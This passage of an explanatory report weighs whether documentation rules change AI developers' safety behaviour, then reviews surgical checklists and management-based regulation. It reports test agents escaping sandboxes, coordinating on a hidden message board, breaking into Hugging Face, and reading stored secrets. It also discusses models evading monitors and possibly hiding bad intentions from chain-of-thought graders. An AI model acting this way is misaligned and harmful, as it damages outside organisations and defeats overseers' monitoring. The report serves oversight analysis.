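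The second was a monitorability score, which measures how well a monitor can judge a model's behaviour from its reasoning. The score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research's reviewer judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error would otherwise have raised about releasing the models. To illustrate the remaining concern, the reviewer imagined that GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts and that the grader penalized it only for doing so. The model might then learn to stop mentioning the wish without changing in any other way, so its monitorability score would stay the same.

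Multiplying 1.5% by 0.1% gives 15 attempts in every million. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake.) The reviewer guesses that the run may have involved ten trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. At that size, even this small share would come to 150 million tokens. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether that is enough to teach a model to keep quiet, partly because the company treats the scale of its training as a commercial secret.

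OpenAI had also run experiments on this question. In all but one, more samples came under pressure than in the training of any affected released model, and the properties of the reasoning that OpenAI measured did not change substantially. The reviewer found this evidence compelling for those properties, but thought that a rare habit such as admitting to bad motives might disappear sooner. The reviewer saw perhaps a 3% chance that the error had led the models to suppress such concerning statements.

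How reassuring all this is depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. Its staff added information to the post to answer the reviewers' most important questions, but they also said some things were fine based on evidence they did not share. The reviewer considered the post very reasonable if readers give the company the benefit of the doubt, but "absolutely not convincing" if they assume it chose what to report in order to persuade.

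### Did the exposed reasoning affect the rewards?

One reader objected in the comments under Redwood Research's article about Anthropic that a reward function can receive a model's reasoning without using it. The reader argued that the affected tasks in Mythos Preview's training, such as office work, had results that a program could check, so the reward would depend on whether Claude had completed the task and not on what it had been thinking. On this view, the mistake was sloppy but had no effect on the model.

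The logic is sound for some reward functions. If the code only compares one total in a finished spreadsheet with the correct answer, including the chain of thought in its input doesn't change the score. In the notation used earlier, *R*(*x*, *z*, *y*) then equals *R*(*x*, *y*) for any *z*.

Commenters questioned whether the rewards were so simple. A developer may well ask a grading model to check an attempt against the developer's general standards of behaviour as well as the task, and such a grader would mark a model down for saying it intended to misbehave. Even a grader that checked only whether the task was complete might penalise a model for writing that it planned to cheat. In another reply, a commenter doubted that Anthropic would describe 8% of episodes as affected if the reward had not depended on the reasoning in any of them.

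Anthropic's wording partly supports the replies. Anthropic acknowledged that the error exposed reasoning to preference models "in some cases" and that this would have applied some supervision to the reasoning, but it did not say how many cases. The 8% is therefore better treated as the maximum share of episodes in which this error could have changed the reward than as an estimate of how often it did.

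Simple grading code can also depend on the reasoning by accident. Suppose a program awards a point if the correct number appears anywhere in the text it receives. A model that mentions the right number in its reasoning but answers incorrectly would still get the point. Training might then encourage it to scatter candidate answers through its reasoning. This would make the reasoning less reliable, though in a different way from learning to hide bad intentions.

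The little evidence from later models is mixed. The reader who wrote about Opus 4.8 in Redwood Research's comments noted that exposure fell sharply after Opus 4.7 without a significant change in how often the model evaded the monitor in SHADE-Arena. This would fit a leak that did little harm. However, Opus 4.8 was less able to control what it wrote in its chain of thought than any Anthropic model for some time, as might happen if the leak had been teaching models such control. The two models probably differed in other ways, so neither comparison is conclusive.

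Ryan Greenblatt, who contributed an appendix to the Redwood Research article, guesses that Claude models put significantly less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's models do. Greenblatt attributes this largely to Anthropic's training, but not mainly to these errors. Claude does not separate its reasoning sharply from its answers and sometimes thinks in the answer itself, so rewards for good answers probably shape the reasoning too. If so, Anthropic could have followed its rule perfectly and still had much of the problem the rule was meant to prevent.

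### Do repeated errors show a bad process?

In the Redwood Research article, main author Alex Mallen worried more about how Anthropic works than about the harm to any one model. Mallen argued that the immediate result was somewhat less reason to trust the reasoning of models that were not very dangerous anyway. But a company that repeatedly lets this happen, and takes a long time to notice, may make similar mistakes with more serious consequences. For example, it might accidentally train a model on the tests it uses to decide whether the model is safe, and then believe the results. Mallen expects such errors to become more likely as developers hand more of their work to AI systems, which may miss them too.

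The effort needed to find the fault matters to this argument, because nobody would blame a company much for missing one that was very hard to find. Mallen estimated that staff could have noticed the larger error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 with a few hours' work, for instance by reading samples of what the reward code received. A process to catch most such faults before training might have taken one or two people a couple of weeks. Mallen, an outsider, presents both estimates as guesses. The second looks optimistic, because Anthropic later reported that repairing the environments and the software behind them took about a month, although that work also covered many other faults.

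Mallen counts three incidents, but in the first there was no strict rule to follow. The other two overlapped, because the larger error was already present in the training of Opus 4.6, the model in which Anthropic found the smaller one. The incidents therefore do not quite amount to Anthropic fixing a fault and then repeating it.

But by February 2026, Anthropic knew that reasoning could accidentally leak into the reward calculation, and had good reason to check whether this was also happening elsewhere. Mythos Preview was in reinforcement learning that month, so a search across all environments might have exposed the larger error in time to protect at least part of its training. Anthropic may have searched and missed the error, or may not have searched widely enough. Either would be a weakness in its process, whether or not the leak changed any rewards.

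In April, Anthropic wrote that the errors it had found in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". It did not think the errors posed significant safety risks in a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

Redwood Research noted that Anthropic did not rely much on readable reasoning when it argued that its models were safe, so protecting the reasoning had not been a top priority. For that reason, Redwood does not treat the incidents as representative of how well Anthropic carries out its safety work in general, and supposes that the company takes more care over measures that matter more to its safety argument.

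The caveat is fair, and it limits what anyone can conclude from these errors about Anthropic's other safety steps. But it fits poorly with some of the company's own statements. Anthropic had stopped putting pressure on the reasoning partly to rely on it more, and in August it described training on the chain of thought as something it works hard to avoid. Its reliance on the reasoning may also have grown, which would make a leak less tolerable. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that one of the company's central claims in August, that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, presumes that staff detect misalignment mainly through the models' reasoning.

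In its review of the OpenAI case, Redwood Research considers it very plausible that training on older models' outputs and rewarding good answers do more to make reasoning hard to monitor than OpenAI's accidental grading of a small share of it did. Redwood also thinks it would be a mistake for activists or company staff to focus too heavily on the rule against grading reasoning.

### What can outsiders infer from silence?

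Outsiders know about these errors because both companies chose to publish them. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with disclosing much more in its August risk report than it had to, some of it alarming. He would have expected mistakes at least this bad, but he would not have expected the company to write about all of them. He cautions that this assumes Anthropic is not silently leaving out the worst ones.

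A developer that has reported no such error may have made none, may never have looked, or may have looked and kept the result private. OpenAI is the best example. Redwood Research's article on Anthropic had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of this kind of pressure, partly because those models seemed so willing to write down their intention to misbehave. The evidence supported that view at the time, but OpenAI later scanned its old training runs and found such errors.

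Nobody can use the published percentages to rank the two companies. Anthropic's 8% is the share of episodes in which reward code could see the reasoning, while OpenAI's 1.5% is the share of attempts scored by one affected grader. The companies also searched in different ways, and a more thorough search tends to find more cases.

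## Were written rules for testing dangerous models followed?

Engineers could break the rule about chains of thought without noticing, but in the summer of 2026 OpenAI continued testing models after its staff noticed them going outside the limits set for them. That July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing for hacking ability had reached the internet from environments that should have been closed, and had broken into outside organisations' systems.

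Both companies had removed some of the models' usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The main protection for outsiders was therefore the sandbox, the isolated computing environment in which a test runs.

### What OpenAI's staff saw

The main victim of OpenAI's models was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, including what its staff had known. The models were working as agents and were each supposed to work alone, but they exchanged notes on an improvised message board inside OpenAI's network.

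| Date | What staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to agents moving through the research network | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | Responders took the service offline and fixed the flaws they knew about; testing resumed on 7 July |
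| 11–13 July | Nothing, while agents broke into Hugging Face | Testing continued |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |

OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote "should have" instead of "could have" and admitted that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

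This account of who knew what comes from OpenAI alone. METR and Redwood Research staff investigated how the agents behaved but did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's own investigation were outside their scope. Obsolete, a publication that calls OpenAI's decisions reckless, objects that the company also kept the investigators from examining how agents later took over a cluster of its research servers. The timeline is more believable because it is unflattering to OpenAI, but the company chose what to include.

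### Which rule applied, and who could stop the test?

In late May, the agents broke a clear restriction by accessing the internet, which OpenAI had not allowed. It is much less clear what staff were supposed to do when they saw this. OpenAI refers to an "existing" AI Safety Incident Response Plan, but does not quote it or say when it took effect. The company is now adding a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents, so the plan probably had no specific instruction for either when the internal team saw them. OpenAI does not say whom the team told, or whether the team had the authority to stop anything.

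This may have been the most useful time to step in. The research model that later led the attack had part of its training while the message board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions.

On 27 June, responders traced an alert to a hacking test called ExploitGym and discovered that agents were using the message board. The agents were moving through OpenAI's own network, which was not part of the task, but the on-call staff advised letting the test continue. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. The staff may have thought that suspicious network activity was normal in a hacking test.

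The word "advised" also doesn't make clear who had the authority to decide. OpenAI now plans to clarify who may pause or end a run, isolate systems and approve a restart, which suggests that staff could not easily tell in June. Nothing OpenAI has published shows that anyone overrode a rule requiring them to stop. More likely, there was no such rule, or it was too vague to settle the question.

Stopping the June run would not have been enough to protect Hugging Face, because the agents that attacked it came from runs OpenAI launched in July. Staff would also have had to work out what the agents had learned to do and keep the tests closed until they had dealt with it.

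They had another chance on 5 July, when they opened a security incident. Responders removed exposed credentials, blocked the route the agents had used to gain control and reported the flaw to the software's maker. These steps were sensible for a break-in but did not deal with the agents' habit of working together to get around restrictions. According to OpenAI, the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders in charge of the response, although other staff had seen the board in May and June. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July. Staff might have connected this information if a written rule had required someone to review every earlier alert about the test before restarting it.

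On 19 July, an alert arrived at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Under a new rule, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. Applied to the 27 June alert, this rule would have favoured stopping, because responders had confirmed that the activity was real. But OpenAI introduced the rule for alerts from programs that read models' chains of thought. Both alerts came from a cybersecurity tool, so the rule might not have covered them.

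### The warnings that executives set aside

Some employees had raised concerns before the breach. The New York Times reported in September, in an article republished by DT Next, that two of them had emailed top executives months earlier because they worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees told the newspaper that the company added no security protocols in response.

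Times reporters saw messages from the exchange, but the employees spoke anonymously. The article discloses that the newspaper is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security and said OpenAI had slowed some development. The article does not quote him denying the exchange.

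OpenAI's blog post supports the employees' warning. The company already used programs to monitor chains of thought in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in the tests involved in this incident. OpenAI believes its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring methods using lessons from the incident.

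Forlini (2026) concluded in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring had been inadequate. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he did not understand why leading developers weren't analysing their agents' logs, a practice he called "101 of agent monitoring" (Fortune, 2026).

Executives do not seem to have overridden a written rule on monitoring. OpenAI did not require chain-of-thought monitoring for all tests in which sufficiently capable models use tools until after the incident, so the employees were apparently asking for a safeguard that was not yet required. A rule would have strengthened their position, because executives would have had to make an exception instead of declining a request. But the same executives could probably have granted the exception, so a rule might not have changed the decision.

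The new monitoring is not a complete solution either. In September, OpenAI disclosed that new safeguards had failed to stop its latest model from reaching the internet. A review of past activity found other unauthorised access that nobody had detected at the time. Even a strict rule for responding to alerts does not help when monitoring misses an incident.

### Did OpenAI's safety framework require a halt?

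OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out how the company will assess and limit severe risks from its models. The rules are stricter for the most dangerous models, those that reach the "Critical" level of capability. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards while developing them, even if it never plans to release them. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reports that OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified those safeguards.

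A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the research model seemed to meet these criteria. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, agreed that it did on a plain reading, but acknowledged that the wording could be disputed. The threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws the agents exploited may not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether its models had met the threshold.

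On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model. It described this as part of its response to the incident, not as a halt required by the framework, so the action does not establish whether the company thought the rule applied.

OpenAI and its critics had already disagreed over the framework in February, when safety experts claimed that the company had skipped required safeguards for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. Johnson pointed out that the model that attacked Hugging Face clearly had it.

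Outsiders cannot settle either dispute, because OpenAI interprets the thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them. A Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders recommends what to do, but the final decision belongs to OpenAI's leadership, which also has to worry about release dates. Some of the company's wording would be hard to violate. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, risk assessment "may take place" during development, so a team that did none at that stage would still comply with that provision.

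In August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) preliminary evidence that Astra, a different model, might meet the Critical threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was already rewriting the framework. Clearer thresholds would help both staff and outsiders, but if OpenAI changes a threshold just as its models reach it, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the company kept its original promise.

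### The internet connection Anthropic did not know about

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest took place in April. All six involved a test environment from Irregular, an outside company that evaluates AI models.

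Anthropic's prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and a misconfiguration that neither company knew about until July.

Anthropic acted quickly once it began the review on 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified the three incidents by the next. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, although it had trouble reaching one of them. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions. Staff had the authority to stop the tests and used it, but for three months nobody had known there was a reason to stop them.

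Anthropic has not quoted any written rule about who should have confirmed that the environment was closed. The prompt was also a document, and it described a safeguard that did not exist, much as the Nimrod safety case listed a fire suppression system that the aircraft did not have. This false statement often led Claude to mistake real systems for part of the exercise. But it does not explain everything, because one model continued its attack after recognising that its target was real.

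In August, Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It had spent the spring strengthening its security and had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. But it had overlooked tests, especially those in outside companies' environments. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally used software to review only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

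Sampling was a poor way to find this fault. Reviewing a random 1% of the runs would have given Anthropic only about a 6% chance of including any of the six runs. Trying to open an outside website from the test machine could have exposed the connection before the first run.

Another developer, Meta, reported the same problem. It said that Irregular had wrongly allowed internet access during a test in which a Meta model broke into a real company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Irregular told the newspaper that it had resolved the issues and was developing new standards for safe testing. Customers that assume a specialist has checked the test environment may all be relying on the same unchecked assumption.

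### What Anthropic now asks of outside testers

Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it also follows itself:

- Testers should run cybersecurity tests without internet access by default, and verify the isolation before every evaluation.
- They should have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access.
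- They should confirm that each task can be solved, because agents often look for other ways to complete an impossible one.
- Each prompt should set limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of describing the environment ("You do not have internet access").
- A monitor should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network activity, and should end the exercise and alert a person if the model goes beyond its permitted scope.

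The isolation check is the easiest of these to audit, because a connection attempt either succeeds or fails and leaves a record. The change to the prompts is also useful, because an instruction to stay off the internet still makes sense if someone has misconfigured the environment. It is harder to check whether supervision was "close" or whether a tester spent long enough trying to break the sandbox.

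An isolation check would not prevent every incident. In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. For tests that need internet access, Anthropic plans to work with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop unauthorised actions.

Anthropic resumed outside testing with the practices in place. In July, it had promised "more rigorous assurance work" with its suppliers, but in August it did not explain how it would check that testers followed the practices. Without such checks, it would again be relying on another company's assurance that the environment was safe.

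### What could better documents have changed?

Anthropic's failure would have been the easier one to prevent with written rules. A written agreement with Irregular could have named the person responsible for confirming that the environment was closed, and required a record before each run showing that a test connection to the outside had failed. Either company might then have discovered the misunderstanding by asking for the record.

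The same agreement would have helped OpenAI less. The company had tested and validated its sandbox, and the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about, so an ordinary connection test would probably have found nothing wrong. OpenAI needed written instructions for responding to warnings, including which events must stop a run, whom staff must tell and who may approve a restart. With these, the on-call staff on 27 June would not have had to decide for themselves whether an escape attempt during a hacking test was serious. The instructions would have made no difference at Anthropic, because no warning reached anyone there.

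Anthropic could also make its isolation check difficult to skip by using software that blocks a test until the check passes. OpenAI is working towards automating some shutdowns, but someone still has to decide when testing may resume, and executives could refuse to accept the delay even if a written rule required it. OpenAI has since paused some training and, in September, decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of its researchers' security concerns. Those decisions came after a public scandal, so they are weak evidence of what it would do about an alert that only its own staff had seen.

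## Have documentation mandates changed behaviour in other fields?

There is little direct evidence on whether requiring AI developers to document their safety steps changes their behaviour. Hospitals and factories have had such requirements for longer, and researchers have compared outcomes with and without them. The results range from a large fall in deaths to no clear effect. Much of the difference seems to depend on what came with the document, such as staff training or an inspector the organisation did not choose.

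### A checklist that nearly halved deaths

In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a one-page checklist for surgery. The surgical team confirms 19 items aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, the team checks that it has the right patient, that any antibiotics were given within the last hour, and that no sponge is left inside the patient.

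*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a checklist at eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to rural Tanzania. It followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The share with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and the share who died in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%.

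Besides the form, each hospital had a local project leader and the support of its managers. The researchers told the leaders where their hospitals were falling short, supplied a training video and visited every site. Three hospitals also began giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the wards, where delays were common.

Haynes and colleagues measured how often staff carried out six of the safety steps. Staff completed all six for 34.2% of patients before the checklist and 56.7% after it. Even with training, keen managers and researchers collecting data, staff missed at least one of the six steps for more than four patients in ten.

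The figures for individual hospitals make it harder to say why patients did better. The largest improvement came at a hospital where complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%, although no patient there received all six steps before or after the checklist was introduced. The share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time did rise, from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell sharply. At another hospital, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, although the share of patients for whom staff completed all six steps stayed at 94%. The new team briefings may have helped there, but the researchers could not measure how well staff carried them out. Chance, or some change unrelated to the checklist, could also explain the fall.

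The study's main weakness is the lack of a comparison group of hospitals working without the checklist over the same months. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew they were being studied (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that the result did not depend on whether a data collector was in the room, or on any single hospital. This weakens the objection, but everyone involved in the project may still have been trying harder.

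### What happened when Ontario made hospitals report

Thousands of hospitals adopted the checklist after the WHO study, often because a government or accreditor told them to. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of operations before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterwards. It covered 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 operations.

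Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. Of 17 specific complications, one became significantly rarer and two became more common. Yet the hospitals reported compliance of at least 98% after June 2010.

Urbach and colleagues could have missed a modest benefit from the checklist, because the margin of error runs from a 20% cut in the odds of death to a 3% rise. Such a benefit would still save many lives across a province. But their figures rule out anything close to the near-halving of deaths that the WHO study found.

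Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, used a stronger design. They introduced the checklist into five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals, one specialty at a time and in random order. The specialties that had not yet received it served as controls.

| Study | Operations or patients compared | Complications | Deaths |
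|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, eight countries | 3,733 before, 3,955 after | 11.0% to 7.0% | 1.5% to 0.8% |
| Haugen and colleagues, Norway | 2,212 without the checklist, 2,263 with all of it | 19.9% to 11.5% | 1.6% to 1.0% (not significant) |
| Urbach and colleagues, Ontario | 109,341 before, 106,370 after | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) |

The Norwegian figures in the table exclude 820 operations in which staff were supposed to use the checklist but used only part of it or none. Excluding them could make the checklist look more effective than it is, because staff may be most likely to skip it when a patient is already in trouble. When the researchers included those operations, complications still fell by 7.5 percentage points, compared with 8.4 without them.

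A more serious problem is that the mix of operations changed. Orthopaedic surgery made up 33% of the operations without the checklist and 55% of those with it. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, criticises the trial for this. Haugen and colleagues adjusted for the difference and still found a large effect, although five specialties is a small number to randomise. The same review describes a trial at an Indian hospital that randomly assigned 700 patients to surgery with or without the checklist. Deaths fell in that trial but the total complication rate did not, which is roughly the reverse of the Norwegian result.

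Later reviews suggest a benefit but do not settle its size. González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, assessed three meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. All three linked the checklist to fewer deaths and complications. But most of the underlying studies were observational, and González Mariño, using a standard tool for grading reviews, rated overall confidence in the results as "critically low". *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* includes Scotland's national programme, where deaths after surgery fell by 36.6% in relative terms. Large roll-outs therefore do not all produce Ontario's result, though surgery also tends to get safer over time for other reasons. The checklist probably helps teams that use it properly, but by less than the first study suggested.

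### Ticked boxes and spoken words

Ontario's hospitals reported the 98% figure themselves. Typically, a nurse in the operating room decided whether the team had completed the checklist, and the hospital passed on the total. *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* (The Hospitalist, 2014) reports that Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, doubts figures of this kind.

For *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014), Gagliardi, Straus, Urbach and colleagues interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists from eight Canadian provinces, including 17 from Ontario. Most said that teams went through the checklist incompletely and inconsistently, and several said that staff marked it complete when it was not. An Ontario surgeon said that nurses were "biased to mark it complete", because otherwise a manager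 would ask why the operation had gone ahead. The researchers had invited more than 900 people, so those who took part may have had stronger views than their colleagues. Still, the surgeon's explanation makes sense, because a nurse was more likely to get into trouble for leaving a box blank than for ticking it falsely.

*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared patients' electronic records with video and sound recordings of 45 gynaecological operations in one operating room at a Danish hospital. According to the records, staff completed 89% of the checklist items, but the video showed that they completed 47%.

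| Checklist item | Complete in the record | Complete on video |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, before the first cut | 100% | 100% |
| Surgeon's review of what might go wrong | 91% | 69% |
| Whether the patient needs antibiotics | 69% | 11% |
| Introductions by the team | 96% | 7% |
| Working pulse oximeter (a blood-oxygen monitor) | 80% | 2% |
| Correct position of the patient | 96% | 0% |

The video figures understate how careful the staff were. Møller and colleagues scored an item as done only if somebody said it aloud at the right time. Staff did check the pulse oximeter, but silently. They counted instruments and sponges aloud in every operation, but often earlier than the checklist required. When they discussed the patient's position, they did so before the anaesthetic instead of before the first cut. These were breaches of the procedure, but the patient may have been just as safe.

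Speaking aloud still matters, because a surgeon who hears that the patient may lose a lot of blood can prepare for it, but can't if the anaesthetist checks this silently. The records therefore overstated how much the team had shared, even where somebody had done the check. They also understated one check, since the team confirmed the patient's identity on arrival in all 45 operations, but the records showed this for only 39.

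One operating room in Copenhagen shows that a hospital can hold records of near-complete compliance while staff carry out about half the procedure as written, though it cannot show how wrong Ontario's figures were. Incomplete forms may be better evidence than complete ones. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* describes a hospital where the compulsory form was in the patient's file for 93% of operations, but staff had filled in every item on only 22%. The gaps suggest that at least some people were recording what they had done instead of ticking everything.

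### Why did Ontario get a different result?

Supporters of the checklist prefer the explanation that staff used it poorly. Urbach and colleagues accept that this may be right, and they cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became compulsory. The odds of death there fell by more than half among patients whose checklist was complete, and did not fall among the rest. But staff may have skipped items during emergencies, when patients were more likely to die whether or not the checklist was complete. Urbach and colleagues think this bias accounts for much of the difference.

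Training is a related possible explanation. Apart from the WHO study, most studies that had found large benefits by 2014 combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer set of checklists. Ontario did not require team training, but 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some kind of educational programme or special effort. These efforts may have been poor. People told Gagliardi and colleagues that their hospital had announced the checklist by letter or memo, and some still did not know who was supposed to lead it. By contrast, ECRI (2014), an American patient-safety organisation, describes a children's hospital that raised adherence from 30% to 96% of operations in two years. The hospital let staff adapt the checklist and spelled out what it expected from each role, which its first attempt had not done. There was no comparison hospital, so nobody can say which of these changes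 mattered.

Ontario's patients also had less to gain, since about 61% of the operations did not involve a hospital stay and a fifth were on the eye. However, deaths did not fall significantly among patients who stayed in hospital either (1.71% before, 1.58% after). The WHO study also found no clear reduction in its four hospitals in high-income countries, where deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance. Deaths clearly fell in its four hospitals in poorer countries, from 2.1% to 1.0%.

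Two other criticisms of the study are not strong on their own. Critics say that three months was a short time to judge the programme, but longer and shorter periods gave similar results, and Haynes and colleagues had started counting in the first week of use. Critics also object that Urbach and colleagues relied on administrative data, which can miss complications but rarely miss a death. A rebuttal published by Longwoods warned that the Ontario paper might do patients a disservice. One of the rebuttal's authors had travelled across Canada helping to introduce the checklist, and so knew the work at first hand but also had a stake in its success.

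The remaining explanation is that earlier studies exaggerated the effect. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting the checklist and three had significantly more. With 101 hospitals and the usual 5% threshold, about five would show a significant change by chance alone. If only the six that improved had published their results, the checklist would have looked very successful. Urbach and colleagues avoided this problem by including almost every hospital in the province.

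Ontario's policy changed what hospitals reported, but it is unknown whether it changed what surgical teams did, because nobody independently observed them. That gap in the evidence is the most useful lesson for anyone planning to require AI developers to report on themselves.

### Laws that require firms to write their own plans

The surgical checklist prescribes the same steps for everyone. Lawmakers cannot do that when they don't know the right steps, and some have instead required each firm to work them out. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, named this approach and compared it with two older ones. A regulator worried about a toxic solvent could order every factory to install a particular filter, or set a limit on emissions and let factories decide how to meet it. Under management-based regulation, each factory must study its own processes, identify where the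 solvent escapes and write a plan to reduce the loss.

Coglianese and Lazer use cases from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection to argue that management-based regulation suits industries in which firms differ greatly and regulators have trouble measuring the outcome. If all factories were alike, a regulator could write one rule for all of them, and if it could easily measure the harm, it could set a limit. Coglianese and Starobin (2020), in a chapter also called *Management-Based Regulation*, add that firms may find cheaper ways to reach the goal than a regulator would have chosen.

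AI development fits this description well. Training methods differ between companies and change within months, and no regulator can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly. These conditions make self-written plans attractive, but they also make them hard to enforce. An inspector who cannot measure the outcome has to judge the plan, and Coglianese and Lazer found considerable ambiguity about what "good management" means. They concluded that regulators have to do more than require a plan and must step in at several stages, which demands much closer involvement with firms than other kinds of regulation do.

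The best-known test of such laws is Bennear (2007), *Are management-based regulations effective?* Fourteen American states had required plants that used toxic chemicals to review their production processes and set goals and procedures for reducing the risk. The laws did not specify how to reduce it or by how much. Bennear compared plants in these states with plants in states without such laws, before and after the laws took effect, and found that plants under the laws cut their toxic releases by more.

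This is encouraging for documentation, since the laws mostly required planning. A plausible reason is that managers learned something they wanted to know from the plans. The plant has paid for any chemical that leaks into the air, so a manager who finds a leak has a reason to fix it even without a threat from the state. Many AI safety steps offer no such saving. For example, keeping a model's reasoning away from the reward function takes effort now and mainly protects against a problem that may appear much later.

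A separate study, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, used differences in when states adopted pollution-prevention programmes and reported strong evidence that these programmes can affect pollution. It also found a significant effect from the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990.

Comparisons between states cannot fully separate the effect of planning laws from other differences, because states that pass these laws may also have stricter officials or more public concern about pollution. The data may also be unreliable, because plants report their own toxic releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. Plant managers may report more leaks because they have started looking for them, or fewer because they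 fear attention and know that nobody will check.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the firms they audit. Gujarat already required highly polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and send a report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions could expect to lose the customer.

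Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Working with the regulator, they randomly selected some plants for a different arrangement:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund, not from the plant.
3. A second team went back to some plants and repeated the measurements.
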